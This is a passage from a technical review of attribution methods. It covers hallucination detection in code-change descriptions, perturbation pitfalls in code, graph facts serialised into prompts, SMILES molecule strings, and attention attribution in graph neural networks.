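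To explain a prediction, Treviño Gavito and colleagues multiply the attention weights along every path through the layers and pick the input group where the strongest path starts. Attention rollout adds up the paths instead, so it can favor a different group. If one group has a single path of 0.30 and another has two paths of 0.20, the first has the strongest path, but the second has the higher total, 0.40. They also explain a simpler model with one attention head per layer, trained to imitate the original. They say they aim for plausible explanations that need not be faithful.

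### Code changes

Developers usually see a change to a program as a diff, which marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, and includes some unchanged lines for context. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) tested whether attribution scores can reveal when a model's description of a diff is wrong. The models wrote either review comments or commit messages, which summarise a change. People judged that 43 to 47% of the review comments and 14 to 22% of the commit messages contained a hallucination, depending on the model.

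For each generated token, they used Input × Gradient to find the highest score of any token in the diff, and then averaged over the $T$ generated tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i A_{it}$$

They computed the same measure separately for changed lines, unchanged lines and the text the model had already written. They expected a faithful comment to depend strongly on the diff, and a hallucinated one to depend more on the model's own words.

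No single measure did much better than guessing. Given one hallucinated and one correct text picked at random, the best measure told them apart 56.6% of the time for reviews and 61.7% for commit messages, where guessing gives 50%. Combining measures raised this to 69.1% and 75.3%. Liu and colleagues single out attribution and model confidence as useful parts of the combination, but the overall figures don't show how much attribution added because they cover up to 26 measures, including comparisons with human-written text.

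One of their examples suggests that the scores are weak detectors because a high score shows only that the model used a token, and the model can still misunderstand a token it uses. A diff defined a constant with the value "orderPath". The model's review comment recommended writing `orderPath` in place of `orderPathKey`, a name that doesn't appear anywhere in the diff. The comment was wrong, but it could well have depended strongly on "orderPath" in the changed line, which would give it a high score.

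The measure keeps only the highest score, so it also ignores how the rest of the diff contributed. Liu and colleagues often had one model compute the scores for text that another had written. That may help with detection, but it doesn't explain why the model that wrote the text made the mistake.

Code also causes problems for perturbation. Deleting a closing bracket can change how everything after it is nested, so the bracket would get a large score for a reason unrelated to the question. A variable may occur twenty times, and deleting one occurrence leaves nineteen others. Renaming the variable everywhere is a cleaner test because the program still does the same thing. If more than the name changes in the output, the model was relying on the name's ordinary meaning.

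*CoHalLo* (December 2025) describes a method that reconstructs a program's syntax tree from a model's internal vectors and compares it with the real tree. Places where the two differ are likely errors. The comparison can show where the model misread the code's structure, which a list of token scores can't do, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt caused the mistake.

### Graphs and molecules as strings

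Some dialogue systems store facts about a user as a graph and copy parts of it into the prompt. *G-Long* (2026) writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, then joins the facts into one string placed before the conversation. For example, the model would need both "Anna, sister of, Ben" and "Ben, lives in, Oslo" to answer where Anna's brother lives.

We can add up the token scores for "Ben" in two ways. Adding the scores of both mentions measures how important Ben is, while adding the scores of the three parts of each fact measures how important that fact is and counts the two mentions separately. The order of the facts is arbitrary, but it can still affect the scores, because in a decoder-only model the second mention of Ben can attend to the first but not the other way round. Shuffling the facts and averaging the scores by fact would show how much the scores depend on the order.

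Chemists also write molecules as strings. In SMILES notation, letters stand for atoms, listed in the order of a walk through the molecule. The walk can start at different atoms, so ethanol can be `CCO` or `OCC`. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, is `C1CCCCC1`, where the two digits show that the first and last carbons are bonded. A heatmap would place these two atoms at opposite ends. If every character is a token, chlorine (`Cl`) splits into `C`, which looks like carbon, and `l`.

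In *A Transformer Model for Predicting Chemical Reaction Products from Generic Templates*, Ozer, Lamprier and colleagues (2025) trained a small encoder-decoder model that reads molecules one character at a time. It takes the starting molecules and a template describing the reaction, and predicts the product. They had also tried a vocabulary of about 10,000 larger pieces, which would give fewer and more meaningful tokens to score, but the model then generalised poorly.

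Ozer and colleagues conclude from their interpretability analysis that the template gives the model crucial information. How interesting this is depends on how specific the template is. In the standard dataset, which comes from patents, each template nearly specifies the product, so the model can copy most of its answer and we would expect the template to score highly. Their own 20 templates are much more general, for example "turn a single bond into a double bond", so the model has to work out where the rule applies.

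Graph neural networks take the graph directly, without turning it into a string. Each node has a vector, and in every layer it attends only to its neighbours and itself. People have often explained such networks by averaging each edge's attention weight over the layers. Shin, Li and colleagues object in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) that this average ignores how information reaches the node we want to explain.

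In their example, a network has two layers, and the edge from node 40 to node 27 has a weight of 0.9 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The average is 0.575. But what node 27 collects in the first layer still has to pass through the second, where node 27 gives its own earlier vector a weight of only 0.25. The edge's score for node 27 is therefore

$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$$

The difference is larger for edges further from node 27. Node 70 is two steps away, so its edge to node 40 can affect node 27 only through the first layer. If that edge had a weight of 0.9 in both layers, its average would be 0.9, but its score would be $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$.

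Shin and colleagues report that scores from their method, GATT, are more faithful than averages on both artificial and real graphs. Like attention rollout, GATT leaves out the size and direction of the vectors. It also depends on the network following the edges of the graph. A language model that receives the same graph as a string isn't restricted to those edges, because every token can attend to every earlier one.
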